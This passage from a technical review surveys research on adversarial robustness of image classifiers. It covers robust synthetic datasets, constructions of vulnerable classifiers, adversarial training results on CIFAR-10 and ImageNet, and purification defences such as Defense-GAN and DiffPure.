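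The new dataset worked well for kernel regression itself, at least against the ordinary attack. With 5,000 optimised MNIST images, the best classifier had a clean accuracy of 96.31% and a robust accuracy of 76.62% at a limit of 0.3. Neural networks trained on optimised data resisted the ordinary attack but not AutoAttack. A small convolutional network trained on an optimised CIFAR-10 dataset kept 67.03% accuracy against the ordinary attack at 8/255, compared with 31.49% for the same network after adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy fell to 0.00%, while the adversarially trained network kept 26.18%. On MNIST, the network trained on optimised data also scored 0.00% under AutoAttack, and the adversarially trained one scored 88.77%.

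The optimised CIFAR-10 dataset gave the small network apparent robustness only after about 250 passes, by which time the training loss had reached zero. This resembles the delayed robustness that van den Beemt and colleagues traced to failing attacks. Even so, at an ℓ2 limit of 0.25, a VGG11 trained on the dataset kept 31.41% accuracy against AutoAttack, though a ResNet20 kept only 0.69%. Tsilivis and colleagues conclude that getting robustness from data alone is "more challenging than previously thought".

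Wu and colleagues had more success with a similar idea. They used a neural network instead of kernel regression and repeated three steps. They updated the network on the current version of the dataset, attacked the original images to fool that network, and then adjusted the dataset so the updated network would do better on the attacked images. The labels stayed the same. To evaluate a dataset, they fine-tuned a network on it after standard training. The table gives accuracy against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

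| Images used for fine-tuning | ℓ2 limit 0.25 | ℓ2 limit 0.5 | ℓ∞ limit 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 9.85% | 0.04% | 0.02% |
| Adversarial examples made on a standard network | 47.05% | 21.33% | 17.86% |
| Adversarial examples made on a robust network | 11.68% | 0.39% | 0.21% |
| Optimised dataset | 59.52% | 27.35% | 26.79% |

With the optimised dataset, clean accuracy was between 85% and 87%, compared with 93.23% for the original. A version with a tenth as many images still gave 42.61% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 limit of 0.25. These gains hold under AutoAttack, so the kernel method's failure does not mean that every optimised dataset will fail. The robust accuracies are still well below the 82.48% and 70.90% that Ilyas and colleagues measured for adversarial training at the two ℓ2 limits, though they used a different network and different attacks.

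### Very small synthetic datasets

Dataset distillation compresses a large dataset into a few synthetic images per class. Compression alone does not make networks robust. Tsilivis and colleagues found that networks trained on ordinary distilled versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10 had almost no robust accuracy. More recent methods compress the data in ways designed to make the trained networks robust.

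Lai, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Dataset Distillation by Matching Adversarial Trajectories*, recorded the weights of a network at many points during adversarial training. They then searched for synthetic images on which standard training would move a network along the same path. If θₜ and θₜ₊ₘ are two sets of recorded weights, and θ′ is the result of starting at θₜ and training on the synthetic images, the search makes

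‖θ′ − θₜ₊ₘ‖² / ‖θₜ₊ₘ − θₜ‖²

as small as possible. At first this failed, because the weights changed too abruptly during adversarial training for a few images to reproduce the path. With ten images per class, robust accuracy was 4.80%, below the 5.55% from ordinary training paths. Replacing the recorded weights with a running average raised it to 11.85%.

That figure is for CIFAR-10 under a 10-step attack at 4/255. Lai and colleagues reached 14.33% with one image per class and 10.72% with fifty. Under AutoAttack, they report 12.21% with one image per class, compared with 8.21% for an ordinary distillation method. All these numbers are close to 10%, which is what a classifier would score on CIFAR-10 under any attack if it gave every image the same label. On CIFAR-100, where such a classifier would score 1%, the results are about 4%, which is proportionally further above the baseline but still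 very low.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your Margin and Boundary*, attack the synthetic images during distillation and focus on those easiest to push into the wrong class. Their objective also makes a network represent each image and its attacked version alike, while keeping different classes apart. A network trained on fifty distilled CIFAR-10 images per class had 64.73% clean accuracy. At an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255, its robust accuracy was 27.53% under a one-step attack and 27.04% under a many-step attack. The best earlier robust distillation method in their comparison scored 25.12% and 20.90% against the same attacks.

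The limit of 2/255 is only a quarter of the usual 8/255. At four of the five dataset sizes that Li and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, the many-step attack also did slightly less damage than the one-step attack. With ten images per class, for instance, accuracy was 29.12% under the many-step attack and 28.24% under the one-step attack. An attack with more steps should normally do at least as much damage, so the slopes it follows may be misleading, although differences of less than one percentage point could have other causes. All five attacks in their main comparison follow slopes. They ran AutoAttack separately.

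### What the new images carry over

All the datasets that gave ordinary networks some robustness came from a process that included simulated attacks. This weakens the inference that the original photographs caused the vulnerability, because the new images may just transfer the effects of adversarial training.

Lai and colleagues' method is the clearest case, since they choose images to reproduce the weights of an adversarially trained network. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment is also a form of distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. They point out that networks with other architectures gave the same results, so the images cannot merely store the original network's weights. But the images could still record which patterns the robust network had learned to use. When Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the dataset from a standard network instead, robust accuracy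 at 0.25 was only 0.82%, so the benefit depended on having a robust network to copy.

However, Wu and colleagues got 47.05% at the same limit without using a robust network. They fine-tuned on correctly labeled adversarial examples made on a standard network, which amounts to one round of adversarial training done in advance and saved as images. Adversarial examples made on a robust network gave only 11.68%, probably because they change the features that a robust network uses, so training on them does little to stop a standard network from relying on fragile ones.

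Wu and colleagues also work out the ideal robust dataset for a version of the many-weak-features example, in which the strong feature matches the label with probability p. The ideal dataset keeps the strong feature and sets every weak feature to the same constant. A support vector machine trained on it can use only the strong feature, so its accuracy is p with or without an attack. This supports the claim that fragile features in the data cause the vulnerability, since removing them eliminates it. But building this dataset requires knowing how far the attacker can shift each feature. If the attacker could shift the weak features only by much less than the difference between their class averages, those features would still be useful under attack, and removing them would lower accuracy for no benefit.

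## Whether the same data can yield both robust and vulnerable models

Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018) showed in *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* that two classifiers can give the same answers on all natural data even though one is much easier to fool, which should not happen if training data alone made classifiers vulnerable. They assumed that a robust classifier exists and asked whether they could turn it into one that performs just as well on natural images but fails under tiny perturbations.

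### Building a vulnerable copy

Their simplest construction is a general version of the two-point drawing. A linear classifier has a list of weights w and chooses between two classes by the sign of w · x. Suppose natural images never vary in some direction u of length 1, so that u · x = 0 for all of them. The new classifier has the weights

w′ = w + k·u,

where k can be any number. Its score for a natural image is w · x + k(u · x), which equals w · x, so both classifiers give the same answer. To fool the new classifier, an attacker can reflect the image in its decision boundary, which reverses the sign of the score. The distance from the image to its reflection is

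2|w · x| / ‖w′‖.

Raising k makes ‖w′‖ larger and leaves w · x unchanged, so we can make the perturbation as small as we like. If w has length 1 and is perpendicular to u, setting k to 100 makes the perturbation about 100 times shorter.

Tanay and colleagues tried this on MNIST threes and sevens, using the direction in which the training images vary least. They built five classifiers with k ranging from 0 to 100. All five had a 2.0% error rate, but those with a higher k were easier to fool.

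They also altered a network with several layers by adding a chain of units that carries the value p of an image's top-left pixel through the network and adds k·p to the score for the digit 0. In MNIST images, this pixel is always black, with a value of 0. If another digit's score is 5 higher than the score for 0 and k is 1,000, raising that one pixel by slightly more than 0.005 makes the network classify the image as 0.

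Most datasets have no pixel that is always black. Tanay and colleagues edited the first layer of a network trained on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, so that it responded strongly to 32 directions in which the images vary very little. Accuracy stayed at 92.0%, but the median ℓ2 length of a successful perturbation fell from 1.5 to 0.067.

The data therefore do not determine how robust a classifier is, even if they determine its answer to every natural image. Tanay and colleagues call directions of low variance a "sufficient condition" for adversarial vulnerability. These directions are sufficient for someone to build a vulnerable classifier, but they do not make every classifier vulnerable, because the original classifier was more robust on the same data.

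A defender of the dataset view can reply that engineers don't normally edit a network's weights to make it fragile. Many classifiers may fit the data, but if ordinary training always produces a vulnerable one, it matters little in practice that robust ones exist.

Another experiment by Tanay and colleagues gives this reply some support. They added a faint pattern to some CIFAR-10 training images and trained networks to assign those images to a chosen class. The pattern used only the lowest-variance directions in the data, which together account for 0.5% of its variance. The networks learned to respond to the pattern even when only 0.1% of the training images contained it, so ordinary training can make a network sensitive to directions in which natural images hardly vary. However, the researchers had planted a useful signal in those directions, so the experiment does not show what training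 does when there is none.

In the two-point drawing, training alone never changes k, the weight on x₂, so starting k at 0 gives the robust boundary. Adding a penalty on large weights can also straighten a tilted boundary. So even if all ordinary learners reach fragile solutions, part of the reason may be their starting weights and objective, which engineers can change.

### A test with 66 million images

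The synthetic images in *When adversarial examples are excusable* let researchers test how an ordinary learner behaves off the manifold. Each is a 60 × 60 greyscale image of a curve, and the task is to decide whether the curve crosses itself. A formula turns 1,200 random numbers, called the latent code, into the curve, so the manifold consists of the images the formula can produce. The researchers could compute the true label from the curve's coordinates, even after an attack changed the latent code.

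A ResNet-34 trained on about 66 million images, each shown only once, classified 98.75% of new images correctly, compared with 97.95% for a network trained on about 2 million images and 89.35% for one trained on about 33,000. The best network was then attacked in two ways, by changing pixels directly and by changing the latent code so that the image stays on the manifold.

| Training images | Attack | Accuracy |
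|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 98.75% |
| Clean | On pixels, ℓ2 limit 0.15 | 12.86% |
| Clean | On the latent code, most effective size | 94.8% |
| With random noise added | On pixels, ℓ2 limit 0.15 | 92.84% |

The pixel attack has an ℓ2 length of 0.15, which would change each of the 3,600 pixels by only 0.0025 if spread evenly. This attack fooled the network on both easy and difficult images, whereas the latent-code attack tended to cause errors on curves closer to the true boundary, which people also find harder to judge. The researchers tried nine sizes of latent-code attack, and the largest were not the most effective, because a large change can alter the true label or make the curve easier to classify.

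The researchers measured distance in different units for the two attacks, so the comparison is not exact. But they chose the most effective latent-code attack, and it still reduced accuracy by less than a twentieth as much as the pixel attack did.

The latent-code attack also counters an objection to the earlier conclusion that gaps along the manifold do not cause most adversarial examples. The objection is that even 66 million samples are sparse in 1,200 dimensions, so many gaps could remain. But if those gaps were the main problem, the attack's search along the manifold should have found many errors.

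The noise experiment gives some support to the idea that the gaps are around the manifold. The noise had an average length of 4.8, 32 times the attack's limit, so it surrounded the manifold with correctly labelled examples. Most of the vulnerability disappeared, even though the architecture, objective and optimiser stayed the same.

Training with noise would probably not work as well on photographs. The paper reports that a similar defence had been much less effective on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Even with the curves, robustness was harder to achieve at higher resolution. When the researchers doubled the width of the images to 120 pixels, the noise-trained network scored 96.50% at a limit of 0.15 but 88.52% at 0.30, which allows the same average change per pixel as 0.15 did at 60 pixels. The researchers expect that an ImageNet-like dataset with more images and cleaner labels would still lead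 to adversarial examples.

### Adversarial training on the same photographs

Engineers can use adversarial training to test, with real photographs, whether the dataset is the root cause of vulnerability, because they can keep the same photographs, labels and architecture and change only the training objective.

The standard CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has no robust accuracy at 8/255, but the best entry without additional or synthetic images scores 58.09%, with a clean accuracy of 86.10%. Better training methods account for much of the progress. Without extra images, the WideResNet-34-10 architecture scored 44.04% in a 2018 entry and 58.04% in a 2022 entry. The leaderboard's top entry scores 73.71%, but it used synthetic images.

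*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the top RobustBench entry for ImageNet has a clean accuracy of 78.80% and a robust accuracy of 62.12% at a perturbation limit of 4/255. Of the 30 ImageNet entries, 29 use no additional training data. At the same 4/255 limit, the basic many-step attack in the earlier transfer experiments fooled a standard ResNet-50 on every image.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reached a higher figure on ImageNet, 71.0%, in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. They adversarially trained a network with a billion parameters on about a billion images from the web, so their result doesn't show what an unchanged dataset can yield. It also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from more data and how much from a larger network.

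These results are hard to reconcile with the strongest form of the dataset view, in which no change of architecture, objective or optimiser can help. Models trained on the same photographs can score 58%, compared with 0.0% after standard training. But a defender of the dataset view can point out that the best CIFAR-10 entry without extra images still loses 28 percentage points of accuracy under attack. The dataset clearly allows much more robustness than standard training achieves, but how much more is uncertain.

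Adversarial training also tends to lower accuracy on natural images, whereas Tanay and colleagues' altered classifiers kept their accuracy. Bunzel compared robust models with standard models of the same or a similar architecture and found that the robust models' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.59 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.52 on ImageNet. This drop fits the idea that adversarial training makes networks stop using fragile features that help on natural images. It also means that adversarial training does more than correct a network's behaviour off the manifold.

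### Whether adversarial training changes the data

The objection that adversarial training fills gaps in the dataset is weakest for a linear classifier, where the same procedure is equivalent to changing the objective. If the correct label y is +1 or −1, the score in favour of the correct class is y(w · x). An attacker with an ℓ2 limit of ε can lower it to exactly

y(w · x) − ε‖w‖.

Adversarial training can therefore subtract ε‖w‖ from each original image's score instead of creating perturbed images. In the two-point drawing, with ε = 0.5 and weights of 1 and k, the worst-case score is 1 − 0.5√(1 + k²), which is about −4 when k is 10 and 0.5 when k is 0. The new objective makes the boundary vertical even though the dataset still has no examples off the horizontal axis.

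Deep networks have no such simple formula, so engineers have to generate perturbed images. These images depend on the network and change as it learns, so although the method looks more like adding data, no one could have collected them as a fixed dataset before training. Saving the images from a single round of attacks also appears to give less protection, judging by Wu and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment.

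Adversarial training is therefore better described as a change to the training procedure combined with the threat model's assumption about labels. Together, these can give a model much of the robustness it lacks after standard training, without any new photographs.

### Architecture, model size and amount of data

Additional data can still make adversarial training more effective. RobustBench lists four CIFAR-10 entries from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), which allow a fairly direct comparison. The first number in each network's name is its depth and the second is its width.

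| Network | Additional data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-20 | No | 85.64% | 56.82% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | No | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Yes | 89.48% | 62.76% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | Yes | 91.10% | 65.87% |

Additional data raised the robust accuracy of WideResNet-70-16 by almost 9 percentage points. With that data, it beat a smaller network by about 3 points. Some of these differences could come from training settings, but the comparison suggests data matter a great deal when the objective requires robustness.

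Networks trained on the same dataset against the same threat model can also differ widely in robustness. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) compared four networks adversarially trained on ImageNet with a perturbation bound of 4/255. Robust accuracy ranged from 42.2% for a ResNet-101 to 62.3% for Swin-L, a much larger transformer. The training schedules also differed, so architecture and size may not explain the whole gap.

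These robust networks did not learn the same decision boundaries either. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each designed so that one network favoured one class and a second network favoured another. Sixty people then chose between the two classes. Each network matched people's choices only about half the time on pictures designed to divide it from another network. Because the two networks disagreed on every picture, only one of them could match a person's choice, which makes that figure less surprising.

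A better test used 17 other robust networks that had not been used to make the pictures. They matched people's choices 67.3% of the time on average, while people matched one another 81.3% of the time. This shows that networks robust to small changes can still disagree about less familiar images. It does not measure adversarial vulnerability, because the pictures often looked unnatural and were not small perturbations of photographs.

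*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compared design choices more systematically. The researchers adversarially fine-tuned 40 pre-trained networks on six small image datasets, using two objectives and three fine-tuning procedures, for a total of 1,440 combinations. They tested each on clean images, three kinds of adversarial perturbation, and common problems such as blur and noise.

Larger networks did consistently better. The top-ranked large network averaged about 66% accuracy across all datasets and tests, compared with about 55% for the top medium-sized network and 53% for the top small one. The overall winner was ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with supervised pre-training on a large version of ImageNet. Convolutional networks also came first on each of the six datasets, which challenges the assumption that transformers are naturally more robust.

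The amount of fine-tuning mattered even more. The 66% average came from updating all the weights for 50 passes through the data. The best average was about 41% after five passes, and about 43% when the researchers updated only the final layer. Within each of the six datasets, the fine-tuning images did not cause these differences. However, the pre-training images varied between networks, and every network was adversarially trained, so the study cannot compare the influence of data with that of a standard objective.

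*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* compared 36 existing models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. It measured the attack success rate, which is how often an attack made a model misclassify an image it had classified correctly. A tenfold increase in training data was associated with a 3.2 percentage point drop in this rate, and a tenfold increase in parameters with a 13.4 point drop.

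Those two estimates overlap because larger models usually have larger training sets (the correlation between data size and model size was 0.59). When the researchers fitted both together, the effect of ten times more data shrank to 0.46 points, while the effect of ten times more parameters was still 12.53 points. On the joint estimate, going from the smallest dataset to the largest would lower attack success by only about 2 points, compared with about 27 for going from the smallest model to the largest.

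The choice of data still matters. CLIP-type models with the same architecture were almost always more robust when trained on larger datasets. DINOv2-G, trained without labels on 142 million carefully selected images, had the lowest attack success rate of all the models, 10.3%. Two other models came close, but they were trained on about 155 times as much data. Image selection may explain DINOv2-G's robustness, but its training method was also different.

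The attacks in this study were also very different from the adversarial examples that the dataset view tries to explain. They included visible geometric masks, colour changes, added objects and artistic versions of the photographs. None was limited in size, and none used the model's gradients. A large model that can recognise a fox behind a pattern of shapes may still fail when an attacker changes every pixel by an amount too small to see.

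Extra data seem to do little against invisible changes to images if training remains standard. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) tested convolutional networks pre-trained on very large image collections and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. Under small, gradient-based attacks, their robust accuracy was similar to or lower than that of convolutional networks without this pre-training. In the CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench, by contrast, extra images helped networks trained to resist perturbations, which suggests that the benefit of more data depends on the training objective.

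## Whether a defence should keep the original data distribution

If a classifier's weakness comes with the data distribution, a defence that restores or imitates that distribution should restore the weakness too. Lindqvist and Izmailov draw this conclusion in their 2020 paper, writing that if the dataset causes adversarial examples, keeping to the original distribution and manifold "could be incorrect", and a defence should reshape the manifold instead. Their 2018 paper with a colleague on AutoGAN, an earlier defence, starts from the same manifold-gap argument but does not draw this conclusion. Lindqvist and colleagues report there that AutoGAN "does preserve the original manifold" and also enhances it. The conclusion can therefore only be inferred from the AutoGAN paper's premises.

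The conclusion holds in the two-point drawing from an earlier section. There, an attacker fools a classifier with a tilted boundary by moving a point straight off the horizontal axis, where all the data lie. A defence that moves each input to the nearest point on that axis undoes the attack and restores the original distribution, so the classifier is right again.

In the many-weak-features example, a defence that restores the original data distribution does not stop the attack. The attack gives the weak features exactly the distribution they have in the other class, so the defence has nothing to correct in them. The strong feature still points to the right class, but 5% of genuine inputs from the other class also have a misleading strong feature. The attacked input looks like one of these, so the classifier still gets it wrong.

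### AutoGAN and the minimax defence

AutoGAN is a type of generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Its generator is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. Lindqvist and colleagues applied AutoGAN to MNIST threes and sevens and gave the discriminator four labels instead of the usual two: real three, real seven, generated three and generated seven. Training with these labels pushes the generator towards images that look real and are easy to classify. To classify a new image, the system passes it through the generator and then the discriminator, and adds the probabilities of the real and generated labels for each digit.

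The generator left unperturbed digits looking the same. It turned some perturbed digits into images that looked unlike anything in MNIST, with little left except the digits' edges. Lindqvist and colleagues conclude that the generator had projected these digits onto an enhanced part of the manifold, but they base this on a handful of example images.

The tests of AutoGAN used random noise and the one-step attack that fooled GoogLeNet, with ℓ∞ limits from 0.1 to 0.4. In the best case without adversarial training, AutoGAN classified 89% of the attacked digits correctly, compared with 1% for an undefended network. Under random noise, its accuracy was up to 49 percentage points higher than an ordinary classifier's.

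These figures are weak evidence of robustness because the evaluation was not adaptive. The attack used only the discriminator's gradient, and the generator then altered the attacked images before the discriminator classified them. Lindqvist and colleagues consider this a strength because they assume an attacker can access only the discriminator. An attacker with access to both networks could compute the gradient through the whole system.

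One of the paper's checks counts against the idea that reshaping the data is enough. In this check, an ordinary classifier trained on the generator's output replaced the discriminator. Its accuracy under attack was 50% at limits of 0.1 and 0.2, the same as guessing between two classes, and 1% and 3% at limits of 0.3 and 0.4. If the weakness came from the original manifold, a classifier trained on a reshaped one should have done better. However, the generator may have reshaped the clean images too little for this to be a fair test.

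Lindqvist and Izmailov's later "minimax" defence has a similar design. On CIFAR-10, it classified 73.90% of images correctly under a strong attack by Carlini and Wagner, compared with 8.73% without the defence. An ordinary classifier scored 83.14% on clean images. Some of the CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign results also relied on adversarial training.

Lindqvist and Izmailov argue that gradient-based attacks should fail because the discriminator learns in a contest with the generator, not by ordinary gradient descent. But the finished system is a pair of neural networks, and an attacker can compute their gradients however they were trained. Lindqvist and Izmailov acknowledge that a small change to Carlini and Wagner's attack defeated MagNet, the earlier defence most like theirs, but they report no attack tailored to their own.

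### Projecting inputs onto a generator's images

Defense-GAN takes the opposite approach and tries to return each input to the original distribution. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, trained a generator G on clean images to turn a short list of random numbers z into an image. To clean an input x, the defence searches for the z that minimises

‖G(z) − x‖₂²

and passes G(z) to the classifier. The search uses gradient descent from several random starting points. A good generator should reproduce a clean image almost exactly but leave out an adversarial perturbation, which it never learned to produce. Samangouei and colleagues reported success on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST against both black-box and white-box attacks.

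*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) then found adversarial examples among the generator's own images, which even a perfect projection would leave unchanged. The real defence projects imperfectly, which blocked this attack. But another attack, which replaced the projection with a simple approximation when computing gradients, succeeded 50% of the time within a reasonable ℓ2 limit.

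A generator can produce images that belong to no class, even when the real classes are far apart. Jang, Jha and Jha (2019), in *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses*, prove this for continuous generators, in which a small enough change in the input z makes only a small change in the image. They assume that the classes lie on separate manifolds, far apart compared with the noise in the data. If z comes from a mixture of fewer normal distributions than the data have separate pieces, the generator must produce some images that the real distribution would hardly ever produce.

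In the two-point drawing, for example, a continuous generator that produces (−1, 0) from one value of z and (1, 0) from another must also produce a point with x₁ = 0 from some value in between. An attacker can push an input towards this bridge between the classes, and the projection may leave it there. Lindqvist and colleagues present a similar bridge as an advantage of their generator, using a series of images in which a three turns smoothly into a seven.

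On this account, projection fails because the generator imitates the data distribution badly. The theorem is therefore a reason to make the generator more faithful rather than to depart from the distribution deliberately. However, it proves only that the bad images exist, not that the search for z often returns them.

*The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017) also questions projection and uses a generator in adversarial training instead. On MNIST, for perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.5, this raised robust accuracy to 96.26%, from 91.88% in the best earlier result it cites. The paper warns that a poor generator may produce images far from real ones, and that training against attacks on those images could make the classifier less robust on real ones.

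### Adding noise and removing it

Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used one to build the purifier DiffPure. It first adds noise to the input x′:

xₜ = √α · x′ + √(1 − α) · n,

where n is standard normal noise and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the time t goes from 0 to 1. The diffusion model then removes the noise, and an ordinary classifier labels the result.

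The noise has to be strong enough to mask the perturbation but weak enough to leave the content recognisable. Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of noisy clean images and noisy attacked images grow more alike as t increases. They also show that the distance between the purified image and the clean original is at most the length of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with t. In their tests, robust accuracy rose and then fell as t increased, while clean accuracy fell throughout. The best values of t were small, around 0.1.

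The proof does not quantify how similar the two distributions become. If α is 0.9 and pixel values run from −1 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32, roughly five times the largest pixel change allowed by a limit of 8/255. But an attacker who changes all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by the maximum still moves the image about ten standard deviations in the direction of the perturbation. The noise alone does not hide such a change, so the diffusion model must remove much of it by moving the image towards the data distribution.

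On CIFAR-10, DiffPure gave a WideResNet-28-10 with standard training a clean accuracy of 89.02% and a robust accuracy of 70.64% at 8/255. The best adversarially trained network in the comparison with the same architecture and no extra data had a robust accuracy of 65.24%. DiffPure also worked against other kinds of perturbation. Under an attack that slightly bends the image, a ResNet-50 with DiffPure classified 55.0% of images correctly, compared with 4.8% for one adversarially trained against ℓ∞ attacks.

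This result is evidence against the claim that restoring the distribution restores the weakness, because the classifier had only standard training. Nie and colleagues used an adaptive attack that computed gradients through the purifier. But they tested only 512 images, and a better attack could lower the robust accuracy.

DiffPure also did more than return images to the data distribution. When Nie and colleagues used the same diffusion model without randomness in the denoising steps, clean accuracy rose slightly to 90.79%, but robust accuracy fell to 39.86%. They suggest that the random version is more robust because randomness smooths the classifier's outputs. Randomness may also make the attacker's gradients less reliable. Different purifiers seem to leave some of the same weaknesses in place, since Wang and colleagues found that attacks made using one purifier fooled systems with other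 purifiers 80.4% of the time on average.

*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) describes the same difficulty in choosing the noise level, since too little noise fails to remove the perturbation and too much removes the meaning of the image. *NADD* (2026) reports that this trade-off still limits robustness against stronger attacks.

One recent response is to follow the original distribution more closely. Much like Defense-GAN, the method in *Adversarial Purification by Consistency-aware Latent Space Optimization on Data Manifolds* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) searches a generator's inputs for an image that matches the attacked one. It uses a newer type of generator, compares structure as well as pixel values, and votes over several reconstructions. On CIFAR-10, the paper reports robust accuracy up to 18.73 percentage points above earlier methods under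 an attack designed for random defences, and 6.54 points above under AutoAttack. These gains are hard to explain if closeness to the original distribution is the problem.

### Images that differ from the training data

Purification can harm a classifier that already copes with unfamiliar images. Classifiers often learn from rotated, cropped and recoloured images, but diffusion models usually do not, because they are meant to generate natural-looking ones. Chen and Lu (2025), in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, argue that a diffusion purifier therefore pulls an unusual image towards its own training data and may remove something the classifier needs.

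MAEP is a network trained to turn an attacked image back into its clean original. When its developers recoloured ImageNet photographs to match the colours of 20 other pictures, the diffusion purifiers they tested lost about twice as much accuracy as MAEP did. Nie and colleagues had also noted that diffusion models are sensitive to colour.

Chen and Lu then tested purifiers on a dataset other than the one used to train them. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100, with AutoAttack at 8/255.

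| Purifier | Trained on | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 81.66% | 0% |
| DiffPure | CIFAR-100 | 61.98% | 61.19% |
| DiffPure | CIFAR-10 | 81.00% | 40.00% |
| MAEP | CIFAR-100 | 73.67% | 76.22% |
| MAEP | CIFAR-10 | 75.37% | 68.75% |

DiffPure gave CIFAR-100 images much less protection when it was trained on CIFAR-10 than when it was trained on CIFAR-100, but it left clean accuracy almost unchanged. This does not fit Chen and Lu's explanation that the purifier pulled the images towards CIFAR-10. If it had, it should have lowered clean accuracy more than a purifier trained on CIFAR-100 did.

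MAEP also worked on ImageNet after training on CIFAR-10, with a robust accuracy of 70.62% at 4/255, compared with 67.11% for a DiffPure model trained on ImageNet. This suggests that a purifier can remove ordinary perturbations without being trained on the distribution of the images it cleans.

All these attacks were non-adaptive, which makes a large difference. Chen and Lu measured a robust accuracy of 87.29% for DiffPure with a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, almost 17 points higher than Nie and colleagues found with an adaptive attack at the same limit. The results on recoloured clean images do not depend on the attack, but an adaptive attack might change the ranking of the purifiers by robust accuracy.

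Chen, Yan and Dong (2023), in *Adversarial defense based on distribution transfer*, treat adversarial examples as an extreme case of inputs from outside the training distribution. Their defence falls between preserving the distribution and leaving it. It adds noise to move an image away from its current distribution, then removes the noise to bring it into the original one, which is also DiffPure's target. During denoising, it uses the classifier's own outputs and a measure of structural similarity to keep the result close to the input.

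Chen and colleagues report 86.7% clean accuracy and 78.1% robust accuracy at 8/255 for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy was higher, at 82.5%, under their adaptive attack. An attacker who knows about the defence should do at least as much damage as one who does not, so the adaptive attack was probably too weak to test the defence.

The method raised accuracy on noisy, blurred and compressed CIFAR-10 images by an average of 12.7%. The ResNet18's accuracy on images with a glass-like blur rose from 42.1% to 76.1%. These gains do not necessarily conflict with Chen and Lu's results. Moving an image towards the training distribution probably improves accuracy when the classifier cannot handle the change to the image, as with blur, and lowers it when the classifier can, as with a new colour scheme.

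### Synthetic images in adversarial training

Adversarial training gives stronger evidence that a defence can keep the original distribution, because robust accuracy rises when networks train on more images that imitate it. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained WideResNets of eight sizes on 5 million to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. The images came from seven generator settings, whose quality the researchers measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID compares the statistics of a trained network's features for generated and real images, and a lower value means a closer match. The settings ranged from 35.54 to 1.65.

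They fitted the loss on attacked test images with a formula that can be written as

L = A/Nᵃ + B(1 + FID)ᵇ/Dᶜ + E(1 + FID)ᵈ.

N is the number of parameters in the network, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the results. The last term is the loss that would remain even with an unlimited number of parameters and images. This term is 0.56 for images with an FID of 1.76, and the formula predicts 0.48 for images that match the real distribution perfectly. The formula fits poorly when the worst images are included, and a more complex one that covers all seven settings gives a smaller difference, 0.55 compared with 0.52.

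A network trained only on synthetic images reached a robust accuracy of 71.7% at 8/255. The same study produced the top entry on RobustBench, which reached 73.71% with one real training image for every seven synthetic ones. Closer imitations of the CIFAR-10 distribution made the networks more robust, when they should have made them less robust if that distribution were the source of the vulnerability.

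Every network in the study was trained adversarially, so the results do not show that the distribution is harmless under standard training. The study also does not test deliberate reshaping of the distribution. Many of the images with a high FID were flawed copies from a generator that had run for too few steps, not images designed to be easier to classify robustly.

The manifold-gap argument is more consistent with the gains from synthetic images than with Lindqvist and Izmailov's advice. If the gaps come from uneven sampling, more samples from the same distribution will fill them, so there is no need to reshape the manifold.

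Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with perfect synthetic images, and that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. Part of the remaining error may come from the threat model. Three members of the team and the AI model GPT-4 reviewed the 2,629 attacked images that the best network got wrong. The researchers classed 727 as invalid because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or turned it into something else. Assuming that people would correctly label every image the network got right, average human accuracy would be 90.46%.

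*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) reports that this was still the best robust accuracy measured with attacks on CIFAR-10 as of October 2026. The paper reviews networks whose output can change only at a limited rate as the input changes, which gives a mathematical guarantee for each image that no perturbation within a given size limit changes the answer. It reports that synthetic images raised the share of test images with a correct, guaranteed answer by up to 8 percentage points. Each doubling of the training set added about 5%, so the benefit continues, but each further gain needs more additional data than the last.

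Images that depart from the original distribution can also help networks cope with corruptions such as blur and noise. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) gave synthetic images an artistic style, which raised their FID, and found that they still helped. For networks trained only on synthetic versions of TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, robustness to corruptions was highest when every image was stylised. The paper concludes that FID is a poor guide to whether synthetic images will help. It did not measure robustness to adversarial perturbations, so its results limit Bartoldson and colleagues' finding but do not contradict it.

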